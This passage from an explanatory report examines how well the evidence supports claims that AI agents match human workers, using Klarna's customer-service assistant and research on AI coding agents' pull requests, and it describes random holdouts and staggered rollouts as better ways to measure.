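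These figures are good evidence that the assistant handled many chats, but much weaker evidence that it did the job as well as people. The change from 11 minutes to 2 is a before-and-after comparison and could partly reflect which requests the assistant took. HubSpot's *What Klarna's AI Assistant Accomplished*, a software vendor's blog post, describes the AI as handling straightforward requests while people dealt with complex ones. If so, equal satisfaction scores aren't very reassuring, because customers with simple requests are probably easier to please. The assistant could have matched the staff's average score while doing worse than they would have done with the same customers. The fall in repeat inquiries is the most interesting claim because it reflects what happened after the chat, but they would also have fallen if frustrated customers had stopped asking.

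The figure of 700 staff is also an estimate. Seven hundred people working 160 hours a month have about 2.9 minutes for each of 2.3 million conversations. This fits the earlier 11 minutes if staff handle about four chats at once, or if a person would have finished many of the assistant's chats quickly. The figure could be right in either case, but it depends on assumptions about what staff would otherwise have done.

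According to The Information, Klarna later reported in the filing for its stock-market listing that the assistant did the work of more than 800 staff and had saved $39 million in 2024. This saving is close to the $40 million forecast and supports the claim that the assistant cut costs, but it does not measure quality.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality", according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). After more than a year without hiring, Klarna began testing a group of remote workers who could log in when they wanted, hoping they would eventually replace the few thousand agents it used through contractors. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* quotes Siemiatkowski as promising that customers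 who wanted a human would always have one.

This doesn't prove that the AI failed, though many people took it that way. Siemiatkowski gave his judgement, not a measurement, and Klarna had also outsourced more of its work during those years, so the assistant may not have been the only cause of the decline in quality. He soon clarified that Klarna wasn't retreating from AI, March (2025) reported in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*. In June he presented human help as a service for VIPs and said that "two things can be true at the same time" (Davis, 2025, *Klarna CEO says company will use humans to offer VIP customer service*).

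By November 2025 the assistant was doing the work of 853 staff and had saved $60 million, according to Siemiatkowski's statements in Customer Experience Dive. The same article puts the staff figure at 700 at the start of that year, although the listing documents had already put it above 800. Such inconsistent figures are a poor basis for deciding how many people a company can do without.

Klarna's records would have supported much stronger conclusions if the company had sent a random share of the assistant's chats to human agents from the start. It now has another chance to use random assignment. EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant* reports that on 17 November 2026 the company gave a small group of users an assistant for shopping, bookings and returns. If Klarna chose that group at random, it can compare those users with users still waiting for the assistant.

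### Code written by agents and by people

Software development has far better public records. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, a contributor proposes a change in a **pull request**, and someone in charge of the project merges it into the code or closes it. AI agents now open these requests in large numbers. AIDev, a widely used research dataset, contains 932,791 of them from 116,211 projects, according to *VeeReview* (2026). Anyone can see what happened to each request, but nobody assigned the work to agents or people at random.

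*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) shows how much the comparison can change. The study covers 349,156 pull requests, from January 2025 to May 2026, for code that sets up servers and networks. It separates "disclosed" agents, which open requests under their own account or signature, from "silent" agents, which leave traces in requests that a developer submits. It also excludes ordinary automation, such as programs that update dependencies, which had opened about a third of the requests that seemed to come from people.

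| Compared with human pull requests | Silent agents | Disclosed agents |
|---|---|---|
| Share merged (humans 78.9%) | 87.4% | 76.3% |
| Raw difference | +8.5 points | −2.6 points |
| Allowing for size, tool and month | +6.2 points | −4.2 points |
| Also comparing only within the same project | −4.0 points | −10.4 points |

Silent agents look better than people across all projects, but not within the same project, because developers use these agents in projects that accept most changes anyway. Those projects are like the easy cases in the call-centre example. They merged 86.2 per cent of their human requests, compared with 75.6 per cent in projects without silent-agent requests.

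Agents also propose different changes from people. The median silent-agent request changed 302 lines, compared with 71 for the median human request. Disclosed agents created new infrastructure in 34.0 per cent of their requests, compared with 21.4 per cent for people. When Barrak and colleagues compared requests of the same type within the same project, in a slightly narrower sample, disclosed agents were still 8.4 points behind, so the type of change doesn't explain the gap. Silent agents were about 2 points behind overall and roughly level on most types. Their largest deficit was in software upgrades, but of the ten refused upgrades the researchers read, automation had closed four as stale and newer updates had replaced three, so those seven closures weren't judgements on the code.

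A closer match compares work by the same developers in the same projects. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this for 567 pull requests made with Claude Code in early 2025 and 567 made without it. Projects merged 83.8 per cent of the requests made with Claude Code and 91.0 per cent of the others, though the agents of that time are long out of date. Even with this matching, the type of work differed. Tests were involved in 18.8 per cent of a sample of the agent requests and 4.5 per cent of the human ones.

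Pooling agents creates its own case-mix problem, because the average depends on how many pull requests came from each agent. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) reports that the Python projects it covers merged 90 per cent of pull requests from OpenAI's Codex and 38 per cent of those from Devin, an agent made by Cognition.

A more basic problem is that merging isn't the same test for everyone. In five projects where nearly all the agent requests came from Devin, *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that 41 per cent of agent requests and 80 per cent of human ones were merged. But human developers can often merge their own work. In one of these projects, Airbyte, someone other than the author had approved only 17 of 162 human requests, and the developers merged 136 of the other 145 themselves. Among requests with outside approval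 in the five projects, the merge rates were 95 per cent for agents and 96 per cent for people. Much of the 39-point gap therefore reflects who can merge their own requests, though the similar rates don't prove that the agents' code was equally good, because approvers had already turned down or ignored more of it.

Human and agent requests also differ in who reviews them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared requests within the same projects and found that, of the requests that were reviewed, 25 per cent of the humans' and 8 per cent of the agents' were reviewed only by people. AI tools took part in reviewing the rest.

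### What happens to the code afterwards

Faults may appear after code is accepted, just as they may after a customer's call ends. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed each line of code that agents and people added to 182 projects over about a year. At the end, 75.8 per cent of the agents' lines were unchanged, compared with 65.6 per cent of the humans', partly because the agents' lines were newer and there had been less time to change them. When Xia and Miller adjusted for the lines' age and compared lines within the same project, developers changed the agents' lines 11 per cent faster, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 15 per cent slower to 45 per cent faster.

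People also rewrite good code to add features, so a change isn't necessarily a repair. Counting only bug fixes, Xia and Miller found a rate 49 per cent higher for the agents' lines (interval 5 to 112 per cent). The absolute difference was small. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0 per cent of the agents' lines and 2.7 per cent of the humans'. Reversals were 42 per cent more frequent for the agents' code, but the interval runs from 43 per cent fewer to 254 per cent more, so it is unclear whether agents' code is undone more often.

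Results from other studies are mixed. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that the odds of needing a follow-up fix within 30 days were 1.62 times as high for agent requests as for human ones. If 10 per cent of human requests needed a fix, about 15 per cent of agent requests would. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged requests from agents with the same number from humans and found that the agents' requests were about as likely to introduce bugs, or less likely.

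Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested how much such results depend on the method by analysing the same 854,139 lines of code in 88 ways. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, nearly always lasted at least as long as human code. Results for Devin depended on the analysis. Across projects, 15 of 22 analyses found that people changed Devin's code sooner than human code when the researchers treated every line as independent. Only 3 did when the researchers allowed for lines in the same project changing together, and none found a difference within projects. The code dates from before August 2025, so the results are more informative about methods than about current agents.

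Seemingly minor choices in an analysis can change its results. People often copy whole files of other programmers' code into a project, and a single update then replaces every line. When Rahman and colleagues included such files, the share of human lines that someone later changed rose from 30 to 50 per cent, while the agents' share stayed at 23 per cent. An earlier analysis misclassified many changes to agents' code because its keyword search for "auth" also matched "Co-authored-by", a line that agents add to their work. Rahman and colleagues also found that Xia and Miller's result on corrections depends on how one separates repairs from other changes. Overall, the evidence suggests that agents' code may need somewhat more fixing than human code, but no study has established how much.

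Company data can mislead in the same way. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. Among requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about 6 points less likely to be reversals. This means that AI-written requests less often undid somebody else's work, but a hurried reader could think that the company undid less of the AI's work.

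### Making the records usable

The simplest improvement is a **random holdout**. The broadband company's routing software selects the calls that suit the agent, then sends a random 5 per cent of them to staff before the agent answers. The company compares the two groups as originally assigned, regardless of who finishes each call. In the earlier example, staff would resolve about 86 per cent of the held-back calls and the agent 80 per cent of the rest, so the company would see the 6-point shortfall even if nobody had recorded how difficult the calls were.

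If the agent could handle 20,000 calls a month, the company holds back 1,000 of them for staff. With resolution rates of about 80 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between agent and staff is about 2.5 points either side after one month and 1 point after six. A permanent holdout also helps the company interpret a bad month. If the agent's rate falls and the staff's rate on held-back calls doesn't, the agent has probably got worse, perhaps because of an update. If both fall, the calls have probably become harder.

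Staff shouldn't know which calls are held back from the agent, or they may try harder on them. A holdout can't show how well the agent would handle calls that the routing software never sends it. To learn that, the company would have to send the agent a few of those calls, starting with ones where a mistake would do little harm.

If individual calls are hard to divide, the company can use a **staggered rollout**, introducing the agent to one office at a time. Suppose Leeds gets it in March and Cardiff in June. Between February and May, the resolution rate rises from 76 to 81 per cent in Leeds and from 75 to 78 per cent in Cardiff. The estimated effect is 5 − 3 = 2 percentage points. This estimate is right only if Leeds would have improved as much as Cardiff without the agent, which is easier to believe if the company chose the order at random than if it let the keenest office go first.

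He and colleagues could not randomize when developers started using AI, because the developers chose for themselves. The number of pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09 between early 2025 and April 2026. The researchers compared the change in each developer's pull requests after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is an increase of about 12 per cent at the start, growing to a factor of about 1.5 with continued use. The rest of the overall increase occurred among all developers at once, so better models or something unrelated to AI could have caused it.

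Even the 1.5 is uncertain, because a developer might start using AI in the same month as an unusually productive project. Using early adopters as the comparison for later adopters also subtracts part of the effect if the early adopters are still improving. Methods that compare only with people who haven't yet started avoid this, but in this company they gave smaller and less certain estimates of the average effect, down to 14 per cent from 42. These methods also have nobody left to compare with once everyone has the AI, so a company should space the rollout stages widely enough to measure the outcomes it cares about.

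Sometimes a company already has an **arbitrary assignment rule**, like the Chinese lender's 300-yuan cut-off, that allows a regression discontinuity analysis. The broadband company might send a call to the agent whenever the expected wait for staff exceeds five minutes. If nothing else, such as an offer to ring back, changes at five minutes, the company can estimate the agent's effect on calls that would have waited about that long, but not on calls in quiet hours, when staff answer at once.
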